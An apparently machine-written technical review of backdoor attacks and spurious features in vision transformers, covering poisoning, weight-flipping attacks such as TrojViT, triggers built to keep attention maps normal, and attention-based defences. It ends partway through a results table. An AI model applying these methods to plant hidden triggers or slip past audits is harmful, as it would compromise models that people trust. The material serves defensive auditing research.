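# Using vision transformer internals to detect backdoors and spurious features

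## Vision transformers, backdoors and spurious features

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies an image by dividing it into square patches, passing information between them through a series of layers, and predicting the class from a single final vector. Like any classifier trained on examples, it learns whatever predicts the labels, which may not be the object in the picture. An attacker may have altered the training data so that a pattern such as a small sticker makes the model give a chosen answer. This planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and the pattern is its trigger. The training data may also contain accidental correlations. If most seabirds are photographed in front of water, for instance, the model may come to rely on the water. Water is then a spurious feature. In both cases, accuracy on ordinary test images can stay high, so auditors have reason to examine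 the model's internals as well as its answers.

### One image through ViT-B/16

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which applies the transformer, by then the standard design for language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. The paper's ViT-B/16 model ("Base" size, patches of 16 by 16 pixels) has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters.

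The model cuts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, since every pixel has three colour values. A learned linear map turns these into a vector of length $D$ = 768, called the patch token. (The two lengths match by coincidence at this model size; ViT-Large uses vectors of 1,024.) The model then places one more vector, the CLS token, in front of the patch tokens, for a total of 197 tokens. The CLS token starts out the same for every image and gathers information from all the patches.

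A patch token does not yet include its patch's position in the image, so the model adds a positional encoding, a learned vector for each place in the sequence. These vectors start with no information about the image's two-dimensional layout, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, neighbouring patches had similar encodings and the encodings showed a recognisable row and column structure.

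The tokens now enter the first layer, which begins with self-attention. This is the only step that moves information from one token to another. Each of the layer's 12 attention heads computes three shorter vectors from every token $i$, all of length $D_h$ = 64: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The weight with which token $i$ takes from token $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{D_h}\right)}{\sum_{m} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{D_h}\right)}$$

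Here $q_i \cdot k_j$ is the dot product of query and key, a score that is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{D_h}$, which is 8, keeps the scores from growing with the number of dimensions. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights. Its sum over $m$ runs over all 197 tokens, so the weights for token $i$ add up to one, and a large weight on one patch leaves less for the others. The head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of values, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. An attention map is typically the CLS token's row of $A$ laid out over the 14 by 14 grid.

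The layer joins the 12 head outputs end to end (12 × 64 = 768), passes them through a linear map and adds the result to each token's vector. Then comes the MLP, a small two-layer network that widens each vector to 3,072 numbers, narrows it again and adds its own result. It treats every token separately. Writing $z_\ell$ for the tokens after layer $\ell$, MSA for the 12 heads together and LN for a step that normalises each vector, the whole layer is

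$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

The residual stream is the running vector to which each part of the model adds its output. It can hold more features than it has dimensions. Some researchers separate these features with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that express activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

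After layer 12 the model normalises the CLS token, and a linear classifier turns it into one score per class. The model's answer is the class with the highest score. A sticker in the corner can therefore change the answer only if attention has carried information from the corner into the CLS token, directly or through other patches. Because each layer adds its output to the tokens, the final image vector can be written as a sum of contributions. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) does this and splits the attention part by layer, head and token to see which heads push an answer towards the background. Swin, a relative of the ViT, has no CLS token, so *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) uses the average over all its tokens instead.

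### Backdoors and triggers

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays someone else to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and checks its accuracy on held-out images before accepting it. The attacker needs a network that passes this check and misbehaves only on inputs with a secret property, the trigger. The paper's backdoored classifier for American street signs mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when they had a sticker on them, such as a yellow Post-it note, but lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images. The backdoor persisted after the network was retrained on Swedish signs, with the trigger still reducing accuracy by 25% on average.

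The usual way in is poisoning, which means slipping altered examples into the training set. It can take very few. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added about 50 to a face-recognition set of some 600,000 and brought more than 90% of triggered inputs to the label they had chosen. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, write the altered image as

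$$P(x) = x \circ (1 - m) + \Delta \circ m$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $\Delta$ the trigger pattern, $m$ a mask and $\circ$ multiplication pixel by pixel. A mask equal to 1 on a small square and 0 elsewhere gives a visible patch. A mask of 0.1 everywhere gives a faint blend over the whole picture, which is one kind of distributed trigger. Other distributed triggers, such as slight warps, move pixels about and do not fit the formula.

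A trigger's size and position matter more for a ViT than for other networks, because a ViT divides the image into a fixed grid of patches. A 16 by 16 pixel sticker that lines up with the grid fills exactly one patch and enters the model through one patch token. Papers call this a patch-aligned or patch-wise trigger. The same sticker moved eight pixels down and eight to the right overlaps four patches, and a distributed trigger slightly alters all 196. In practice, fainter triggers tend to cover more of the image. Among the 20 attacks implemented in *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), all the invisible triggers cover the whole image, while nearly all the visible ones occupy a small region.

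Attacks also differ in how they label the poisoned images. In a "dirty-label" attack, the labels are wrong. For example, the attacker stamps a trigger on a picture of a frog and labels it "dog", which anyone who looks through the training set may notice. In a "clean-label" attack, the labels are correct, because the attacker puts the trigger only on pictures that really show dogs. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) explains that this is harder because a model that can easily recognise the dog doesn't need the trigger and is likely to ignore it. The attacker must first make the poisoned images hard to classify by their normal features.

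The same few attacks recur throughout research on ViT backdoors:

- BadNets, from Gu and colleagues, stamps a small visible pattern on the image and changes the label.
- Blended, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a fixed pattern faintly into the whole image. The models that Karayalçin and colleagues studied use a Hello Kitty picture.
- TrojanNN starts from a network that is already trained. As *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) describes it, the attacker picks internal neurons, computes a trigger that excites them strongly and retrains part of the network.
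- The hidden-trigger attack comes from Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*. The poison looks natural and has correct labels, and the attacker shows the small trigger patch only at test time.
- ReFool, from *Reflection Backdoor* (2020), uses a natural-looking reflection laid over the scene.
- *WaNet* (2021) bends the whole image with a small, smooth warp that people hardly notice.
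- SSBA, from *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), adds an invisible pattern that differs from image to image.
- BPP, from Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, coarsens the colour values (quantization) and scatters the rounding errors (dithering), again too slightly for people to see.

Attacks with the same name can differ in their details. Wu and colleagues classify ReFool as an attack with correct labels, but Doan and colleagues changed the labels of their ReFool images to the target class. A defence that works against the relabelled version may not work against the version with correct labels.

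### Spurious features

A spurious feature is correlated with a class in the training data but does not define it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the standard test case, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have a water background (ocean or lake) and 95% of landbirds have a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Class and background define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so a model that relies on the background has low accuracy.

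*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three species labelled as waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset should be labelled as landbirds. It gives these errors as the reason two training methods did better on a supposedly harder version of the data. Small differences between methods on Waterbirds are therefore somewhat suspect.

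Researchers also use Waterbirds to test models that weren't trained on it. Yeo and colleagues test CLIP, a model that matches images with text and classifies an image by comparing it with the class names. CLIP's bias towards backgrounds, which Waterbirds exposes, comes from its own, much larger training data.

With both spurious features and backdoor triggers, a cue other than the object overrides the object in the model's prediction. An attacker plants a trigger, whereas nobody planted the water behind the birds. Spurious features are also easier to come across, because lakes are visible in clean data, while a clean test set normally contains no triggered images. A typical backdoor sends every triggered image to one label, and some detection methods depend on there being a single target class. Spurious features don't have one, since water pushes predictions towards "waterbird" and forest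 pushes them towards "landbird".

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that backdoors cannot be distinguished from spurious features without assumptions about the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, and left the labels correct. Models trained on the result were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared. Every poisoned picture was still a plausible picture of a cat, so it is hard to say what a backdoor detector should have flagged. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph could make a model predict "tennis ball" without any change to the training set. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) similarly reports counterparts of several known attacks, including patch attacks, in convolutional networks trained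 on clean data.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence rests on some assumption, for example that poisoned images lie apart from clean ones in the model's activations, or that the trigger is small, and that an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define strength as $s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$, where $g(k)$ is the average output on images with the feature for models whose training sets contained $k$ such images. A trigger should score high because a few examples are enough to teach it. Their argument is about what one can infer from data without assumptions, so it leaves open whether someone who has the finished model can find a cue that overrides the object. It does imply that finding such a cue would not be enough to show that somebody planted it.

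### Measures

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. For example, if a model gives the attacker's label to 970 of 1,000 triggered images from other classes, the ASR is 97%. Clean accuracy is accuracy on images without a trigger, and a good backdoor keeps both high. Doan and colleagues used BadNets to poison a ViT on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and the model reached 98.9% clean accuracy and 98.5% ASR.

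A defence can lower the ASR without making the model classify every triggered image correctly. Suppose that after a repair the model assigns 20 of the 1,000 triggered images to the attacker's class, 850 to their true class and 130 to other wrong classes. The ASR has fallen to 2%, but the recovered accuracy, the share of triggered images assigned to their true class, is 85%.

Methods that flag individual inputs are judged by their detection rate (the share of inputs containing the trigger that are flagged) and their false-alarm rate (the share of clean inputs that are flagged). Neither rate means much without the other. If 10 of 10,000 images contain the trigger, a method with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 9 of those 10 images and about 500 clean ones.

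The right metric for spurious features is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and cue where the model does worst. Suppose a model correctly classifies 99 of 100 landbirds on land, 95 of 100 waterbirds on water, 80 of 100 landbirds on water and 60 of 100 waterbirds on land. Its worst-group accuracy is 60%, and its plain average is 83.5%. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group by its share of the training set, where waterbirds on land make up little more than 1%. This weighting raises the average to about 97%. They report similar results for a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network, not a ViT) trained in the standard way, which averaged 97.3% and scored 60.0% on its worst group.

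### What an auditor asks and what an auditor holds

An audit can put four questions:

- Is this model compromised?
- Is this particular input triggered?
- Where in the image, or in the network, is the cue?
- Can one remove its influence without spoiling the rest?

Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others. Plain fine-tuning on clean images, which Wu and colleagues list among their 32 defences, aims to remove a backdoor without first checking whether there is one. A filter that rejects suspicious inputs leaves the backdoor in the model. Methods for deciding whether a model has a backdoor also need a separate test on a collection of clean and compromised models, because a high detection rate on one model's inputs doesn't measure how often the method would wrongly flag a clean model.

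An auditor can only answer questions that their data and model access allow. Someone running a deployed classifier sees suspect inputs as they arrive, and these may include one with a trigger. Suitable clean images are often available too, and most of the defences in *BackdoorBench* require some. With access to the weights, an auditor can read activations and attention maps, or examine the parameters without running any images. The poisoned training set would also help, but users who download a trained model seldom get it.

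Knowing the trigger is the most useful knowledge a researcher can have, and the least realistic to assume. It lets the researcher compare how the model processes the same image with and without the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues do this for most of their analysis, but they say the method is not intended as a defence, since no defender could expect to know the trigger beforehand. The equivalent for spurious features is a set of images with labelled backgrounds, as in Waterbirds, because anyone who has those labels has already guessed which cue to suspect.

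## How triggers exploit patch tokens and self-attention

Some attackers target a ViT's self-attention with a trigger that receives a large share of the attention weights. Such triggers work on nearly every image, but they show up in attention maps. Other triggers work about as well and barely change the maps, so a normal-looking map is weak evidence that an image is clean.

### How one patch can outweigh the others

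When a fixed pattern fills exactly one patch of ViT-B/16, that patch's token enters the first layer as the same vector in every triggered image. When the pattern overlaps four patches, each of their tokens mixes part of the pattern with part of the photograph, so the tokens differ from image to image. When the pattern is blended faintly into the photograph, the photograph still largely determines every token.

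The softmax can turn a difference in one token into a much larger difference in what a head passes on. If one token's score exceeds the scores of the other 196 tokens by $s$, and those are all equal, its attention weight is

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + 196}$$

The weight is about 0.5% at $s = 0$. It rises to 9% at $s = 3$, 50% at about $s = 5.3$ and 94% at $s = 8$, which leaves 6% for the rest of the image.

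Whether a trigger produces the attacker's class depends on the trigger patch's attention weight, its value vector, and how the later layers and the classifier use that vector. A trigger that only attracted attention would hide the object without directing the prediction to any particular class. The attacker usually creates the link to the target class by training the model on poisoned images.

### Aligned, misaligned and blended triggers

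Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *You Are Catching My Attention*, tested whether a trigger's alignment with the patch grid matters. They took two sizes of DeiT, a family of ViTs designed to need less training data, and two convolutional ResNets, all pre-trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned each for one pass over the data with 10% of the images poisoned. One trigger was a white square 16 pixels wide, placed either in the top left corner, where it fills one patch, or eight pixels down and to the right, where it overlaps four. The other was a Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole image at a strength of 2% or 4% during training and 20% at test time. The table gives the attack success rates (ASR) in per cent.

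| Model | Aligned square | Misaligned square | 2% blend | 4% blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T (tiny) | 96.29 | 91.07 | 21.21 | 91.48 |
| DeiT-S (small) | 96.30 | 94.04 | 21.64 | 94.81 |
| ResNet-18 | 91.53 | 92.43 | 94.83 | 99.22 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.08 | 94.58 | 94.73 | 99.89 |

Alignment raised the ASR by 5.2 points on DeiT-T and 2.3 on DeiT-S, while both ResNets had a very slightly higher ASR with the misaligned square. This fits the idea that a ViT learns a trigger more easily when the trigger fills a whole token. However, the two squares were also in different positions, and position alone can affect the ASR. *TrojViT* (Zheng, Lou and Jiang, 2022) reports that an ordinary square trigger on a ViT reached 89.6% in one position and 94.7% in another, a gap about as large as the one on DeiT-T. Separating the two effects would require testing aligned and misaligned squares at many positions.

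The 2% blend result shows resistance only to an extremely faint distributed trigger, one that changes a pixel by at most about 5 of 255 brightness levels. DeiT-T hardly learned the trigger in its single training pass, and its clean accuracy stayed within a point of the original. ResNet-18 did learn it, but its clean accuracy fell by more than ten points. When Yuan and colleagues doubled the blend to 4%, attack success exceeded 91% on both DeiT models.

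They also averaged DeiT-T's attention maps over all layers. The aligned square clearly raised the attention on the patch it covered, whereas the misaligned square and the blend had little visible effect. The misaligned square still controlled 91% of the answers. Averaging over layers may hide a change in a few heads, but an auditor who looked only at these maps would have missed a working backdoor.

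### Triggers optimised to attract attention

Yuan and colleagues then built BadViT, an attack whose trigger is a one-patch pattern optimised to receive as much attention as possible in every layer. It reached a 100% attack success rate on all three DeiT models and all three models of LeViT, a faster ViT variant. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.48 points.

On the same models before poisoning, the optimised pattern sent at most 0.02% of images to the target class. Attracting attention was therefore not enough to make the models choose that class, but it made the link between pattern and class much easier to learn. With 2% of the training images poisoned, a plain white square sent 94.19% of images to the target class on DeiT-T, but with 1% poisoned it sent 0.02%. BadViT reached 95.25% with only 0.2% poisoned.

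The trigger doesn't need to fill its patch either. A 4 by 4 pixel version, centred in the patch, reached an ASR of 99.87%. The linear map combines all the pixels of a patch into one vector, so 16 well-chosen pixels can change the whole token. A faint version of the full-patch trigger reached 98.05% under the tightest limit on how much any pixel could change.

A pattern optimised on ImageNet kept its effect after the researchers gave DeiT-T a new classifier and fine-tuned it on other datasets. On CIFAR-10, the pattern reached 95.71% when they added it to a tenth of the target class's training images and left the labels correct. The pattern evidently exploits something in the pre-trained model's attention that doesn't depend much on the later task. An organisation that fine-tunes a public model could be exposed even if it checks every label, since an attacker can download the same model and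 prepare the pattern in advance.

Zheng and colleagues compared versions of their own attack on DeiT-small with and without an attention objective, which partly shows how much of the attack's success is due to attention. A patch-based trigger optimised only for the target class reached 96.84% ASR and 77.49% clean accuracy. Adding the attention objective raised these to 99.98% and 79.23%, so it helped, but the attack achieved most of its success without it.

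BadViT also leaves traces outside the attention maps, but they can mislead. Yuan and colleagues tested the first 40 classes with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the smallest pattern that sends images to each class and flags a model if one class needs an unusually small pattern. It flagged the BadViT model but named the wrong target, because the pattern for that class was about a thirtieth of the size of the real target's pattern (11.12 against 331.95). Evidently, a one-patch pattern could push images towards a class that the attacker had not chosen. Yuan and colleagues give scores only for compromised models, so it's unclear whether Neural Cleanse would also have flagged a clean DeiT-T.

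### Replacing attention with MLP layers

In *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024) tested attention's role more directly by removing it. They replaced ViT-Small's self-attention layers with the patch-mixing layers from ResMLP, a network without attention. They kept the rest of the design, including the CLS token and positional encodings, and trained both versions from scratch on ImageNet. ResMLP's mixing weights are fixed after training, whereas self-attention computes new weights for each image, so an unusual patch can increase the weight it receives.

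The researchers then attacked both versions with three methods and averaged each result over ten pairs of source and target classes.

| Attack | ASR with attention (%) | ASR with MLP mixing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 69.00 | 54.40 |
| Hidden trigger | 56.20 | 37.40 |
| WaNet | 27.40 | 20.40 |
| Average | 50.86 | 37.40 |

Clean accuracy, measured before the attacks, fell from 78.19% to 72.65%. Subramanya and colleagues suggest that the attack success rate fell because a few trigger tokens can't easily dominate the others when the mixing weights are fixed.

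That explanation is plausible, but the MLP version also lost accuracy, and a network that represents images less well may also represent triggers less well. The same study contains some evidence against this second explanation. ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 66.73%, lower than the MLP version's, but a higher average ASR of 41.33%. CaiT and PatchConv both scored about 82% on clean images, but their average ASRs were 59.85% and 40.00%. Accuracy therefore doesn't determine vulnerability across architectures. These models differ in many other ways, though, and the proper control would be a smaller ViT, with attention, that also scores about 73%.

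WaNet slightly warps the whole image, so no single patch could dominate. Yet in the WaNet row, removing attention cut ASR by about a quarter, slightly more in proportion than for BadNets, so something besides the dominance of a few tokens must be involved.

Subramanya and colleagues added the poison only after pre-training, and then trained only the final linear layer. The rest of the network, including the attention layers, was frozen and could not learn to carry the trigger. The experiment therefore measures how clearly a trigger appears in the final vector of a clean network, and by that measure attention makes the trigger more visible to the classifier. It doesn't show how well an MLP network would resist an attacker who trained all of its layers. The BadNets attack still worked on the MLP version more than half the time, so a backdoor does not require attention.

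### Why results for distributed triggers differ

Subramanya and colleagues measured a 41.80% attack success rate for WaNet on ViT-Base, while Doan and colleagues measured rates between 98.27% and 99.99% for the same attack on ViT and DeiT models. Read separately, the two studies give opposite impressions of how much distributed triggers threaten ViTs. Their set-ups differ in at least four ways, and *PASTA* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) helps narrow down the cause of the discrepancy.

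| | Doan and colleagues | Subramanya and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CIFAR-10, traffic signs, TinyImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| Poisoned share | Under 10% | 0.05% (600 images) | 1% (default setting) |
| Training on poison | Fine-tuning of a pre-trained model | Final linear layer only | Fine-tuning of a pre-trained model |
| Images attacked | All classes to one target | One source class to one target | All classes to one target |
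| WaNet ASR | 98.27–99.99% | 41.80% | 96.65% |

Liu and colleagues also used ImageNet and ViT-Base and got 96.65%, so the dataset is not the main cause. The remaining possible causes are the amount of poison, the layers trained and the choice of source images, but none of the three studies varied these one at a time for WaNet.

The small amount of poisoned data and the restricted training also weakened visible triggers. BadNets' success rate fell from about 98% on CIFAR-10 in Doan and colleagues' study to 69.60% on ViT-Base in Subramanya and colleagues' study. WaNet's fell about twice as far, and the frozen layers are the most likely reason for the difference. A final linear layer can use only the information that the rest of the network encodes in the final vector. A clean network that recognises objects despite small distortions is unlikely to encode a slight warp, but it may well encode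 a sticker, which is more like an object. If the attacker can train the earlier layers, those layers can learn to detect the warp.

Studies also disagree on whether ViTs resist distributed triggers better than convolutional networks do. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, DeiT resisted the faintest blend but the ResNets did not. Subramanya and colleagues found the opposite for WaNet, which had a success rate of 41.80% against ViT-Base and between 12.80% and 32.22% against three convolutional networks. Doan and colleagues found all architectures almost equally vulnerable. An auditor should therefore expect a distributed trigger to work on a ViT if the attacker controlled the training, or could poison a few per cent of the data for a model whose layers were all updated. Resistance is more likely when the user trains only a new classifier on top of a trusted model, although a 42% success rate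 is still a serious risk.

### Backdoors that need no training data

Some attacks leave the training set untouched, so an auditor can't detect them by searching it for poisoned images. In *DBIA*, Lv, Ma and colleagues (2021) used the attention mechanism to generate a trigger, implanted the backdoor with a substitute dataset, and tested the attack on ViT, DeiT and Swin. In a later comparison on DeiT-small, Zheng and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 97.38% for DBIA, with clean accuracy about one percentage point below the original model's. The attack changed about 440,000 of the model's 22 million weights.

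Zheng and colleagues' own attack, TrojViT, changes far fewer weights. Its smallest version altered 84 weights of DeiT-small, or 345 bits, and sent 99.64% of triggered ImageNet images to the target class. Clean accuracy fell from 79.47% to 79.12%. A version with 213 changed weights (880 bits) reached 99.96%. The trigger covers nine patches, or 4.59% of the image. A one-patch trigger reached 99.20%, but with a somewhat larger loss of clean accuracy.

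So few changes are enough partly because they reinforce a weakness in the clean model, on which the trigger already works to some extent. Unlike BadViT's pattern, the trigger is optimised for the target class as well as for attention, and it sent 31.23% of images to that class before Zheng and colleagues changed any bits. On the larger ViT-Base, the figure was 6.67%. As with Khaddaj and colleagues' tennis ball, a pattern's partial success doesn't show that someone tampered with the model.

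Zheng and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker. One changes the model while it runs, using RowHammer, a hardware fault that lets an attacker flip bits in memory. Inspecting the stored file would then reveal nothing, but comparing the weights in memory with a trusted copy would expose every altered weight. The other attacker publishes an already compromised model, and the user has no trusted copy to compare it with. Since the attack alters weights near the output, in the last attention and classification layers, the researchers also tried storing the final classification matrix as a product of several smaller ones. This made the attack harder but did not stop it. The ASR on DeiT-small fell from 99.96% to 75.31%, and the attacker had to change 320 weights instead of 213.

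*DF-LoGiT* (2026), a newer data-free design, adds a logic gate. It defines a trigger with several patch components, a threshold, and a gate coordinate associated with the CLS token. A backdoor that responds only when enough components appear together would be hard to find by testing one suspicious patch at a time, because no component alone would change the model's prediction.

### Triggers that work in other patches

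Most attackers put the trigger in the same place during training and use. Liu and colleagues asked what happens when it moves. They fine-tuned a ViT on ImageNet with a trigger in one patch, then placed that trigger in each of the 196 patches in turn and averaged the ASR:

$$\mathrm{TRE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{ASR}_i$$

Liu and colleagues use "trigger radiating effect" (TRE) to mean a trigger's success outside the patch where the model learned it. In a vision transformer, success averaged 99.30% across the tested positions when the trigger was a pattern that replaced the centre patch, and 79.76% when it was a much fainter pattern added to that patch's pixels. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the average was about 10%, and shifting the trigger by a few pixels was enough to disable it. The two networks differ in size, training and data, so this isn't a clean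 comparison of architectures, though Liu and colleagues report that larger convolutional networks also showed only a limited effect.

The effect is plausible because a ViT applies the same linear map and the same query, key and value matrices to every patch. Moving a pattern that replaces a whole patch therefore changes only the positional encoding added to its token. Position still mattered in some cases. Triggers learned at the centre often failed in the four corners, and a faint trigger learned in the top left corner worked well only in that row and column. Since positional encodings have a row and column structure, the model may have learned the pattern together with part of its position.

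Liu and colleagues used this effect to build PASTA, an attack meant to work with the trigger in any patch while changing the image and the attention maps as little as possible. Its ASR averaged 99.13% over all patches and four datasets. The table below gives results for ViT-Base on ImageNet, and its last column shows the distance between the attention maps of clean and triggered images.

| Attack | ASR at the usual position (%) | Average ASR over all patches (%) | Change in attention map |
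|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.93 | 1.17 | 2.69 |
| BadViT | 99.85 | 99.83 | 8.89 |
| DBIA | 100.00 | 2.33 | 12.02 |
| TrojViT | 99.68 | Not measured | 6.21 |
| WaNet | 96.65 | Not applicable | 1.28 |
| PASTA | 99.56 | 97.70 | 0.37 |

The third column shows that the radiating effect is not a general property of ViTs. BadNets, with a trigger exactly the size of a patch, almost never worked outside its usual position. The size of the change in the pixels can't fully explain the effect's strength, although Liu and colleagues attribute it to that, and stronger versions of a fixed pattern did radiate further in their tests. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, BadNets and BadViT changed the pixels by almost the same amount (42.15 and 42.05), but BadNets averaged 14.27% over all patches and BadViT averaged 100%. DBIA changed the pixels five times as much and averaged 13.51%. It also shifted attention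 a lot, so a large shift doesn't guarantee the effect either. The pattern itself and how the model learned it must also matter.

A trigger that works everywhere is in one way easier for an auditor to find, because a search doesn't need to test the exact position. It is also harder to remove, because the attacker can place it somewhere new in each image or use many copies at once, which weakens defences that cover or drop patches.

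The attention figures are more worrying because they show that an attack can succeed while the model's attention stays close to normal. All six attacks succeeded on more than 96% of images, but DBIA changed the attention maps over thirty times as much as PASTA did. Liu and colleagues measured PASTA's change with the trigger in the top left corner, and report that other positions look similar. They say it remains unclear how the model picks up the trigger with so little change in attention. A small share of attention may be enough if the trigger's value vector strongly affects the model's answer, and attention maps don't show value vectors.

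PASTA reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet from 77.34% to 73.38%, a loss that a user might notice with a good reference model to compare against. (Liu and colleagues put the largest loss at 2.96 points, but the difference between these figures is 3.96.) PASTA also requires full control of training, because the attacker adjusts the trigger and the weights together to keep the attention maps normal. An attacker who can only add images to a dataset can't do that directly, but may not need to. On CIFAR-10, plain BadNets changed the attention maps less than PASTA did (0.62 against 1.10) and still succeeded on 99.67% of triggered images.

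## Finding the trigger in attention maps

If a trigger is a small visible patch, a heatmap made from a ViT's attention weights often shows where it is, and covering that spot stops most attacks. Heatmaps are much less useful against distributed triggers. A clear hot spot may also have nothing to do with a backdoor, because many clean ViTs attend strongly to patches of empty background.

### From attention weights to a heatmap

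The simplest heatmap shows the CLS token's attention to each patch token in the last layer, averaged over the heads. But earlier layers have already added information from other patches to each patch token, so a large weight on the token for a bird's wing could partly reflect a sticker in the corner.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which traces the weights back through every layer to the input. For each layer $\ell$, let $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ be the attention matrix averaged over the heads. Rollout mixes it equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual path on which each token keeps its own vector, and then multiplies the layers together:

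$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)}\,\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The CLS token's row of $R$ is the heatmap. Each entry sums over all the paths information could have taken from one patch to the CLS token.

Take a model with two layers and three tokens: the CLS token, a patch showing the object and a patch showing a trigger, in that order. Suppose the first layer has

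$$\bar{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.2 & 0.4 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.70 & 0.10 & 0.20 \\ 0.05 & 0.55 & 0.40 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.90 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, only the CLS token's row matters for the heatmap. Let it be (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), which becomes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) after mixing with the identity. The CLS row of $R$ is then

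$$0.6\,(0.70, 0.10, 0.20) + 0.3\,(0.05, 0.55, 0.40) + 0.1\,(0.05, 0.05, 0.90) = (0.44, 0.23, 0.33)$$

In the raw last-layer map, the object gets three times as much attention as the trigger (0.6 against 0.2). In the rollout, the trigger scores higher than the object (0.33 against 0.23) because both the CLS token and the object's token attended to the trigger in the first layer.

Rollout is an approximation because it gives the residual path half the weight in every layer, regardless of how much attention actually adds to the token, and ignores the value vectors and the MLPs. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the "information flow" in a rollout as a property of the rollout matrices rather than the exact evolution of the model's hidden states.

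Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on language models. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, replaced each input word in turn with a marker for an unknown word, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. On a sentiment classifier, where they used gradients to measure importance, the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout, so rollout was still nearly uninformative on that model.

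A rollout is also the same whichever class the auditor asks about, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. GradRollout makes the heatmap specific to one class. Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, describe it as multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the class score before averaging over the heads. With $H$ heads and a score $s_c$ for class $c$, the averaged matrix becomes

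$$\bar{A}^{(\ell)}_c = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}} \circ A^{(\ell,h)}$$

The gradient for an attention weight measures how much the class score would change if the weight changed slightly. Suppose a head gives the object a weight of 0.5 and the trigger 0.2, and the gradients of the attacker's class score are 0.1 for the object and 2 for the trigger. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.05 for the object and 0.4 for the trigger, so the trigger ranks higher even though it received less attention.

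### Covering the hottest spot

Subramanya and colleagues used the heatmap in a defence that runs on every incoming image. The model classifies the image, and GradRollout produces a heatmap for the predicted class. The defence places a black square over the hottest spot, and the model classifies the image again. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's target class in advance, because the model predicts that class whenever the trigger succeeds.

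They tested this against the hidden-trigger attack, in which the trigger never appears in the training images. Each poisoned model had one source class and one target class. In one pair, for example, the attacker wanted the model to label mountain bikes "iPod". An ImageNet class has 50 validation images, so each average over ten pairs covers 500 images. The trigger was a 30-by-30-pixel square, about 1.8% of the image, and the black square was the same size. For the convolutional networks, they used Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method that takes gradients at a late convolutional layer.

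| Model | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | Overlap with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
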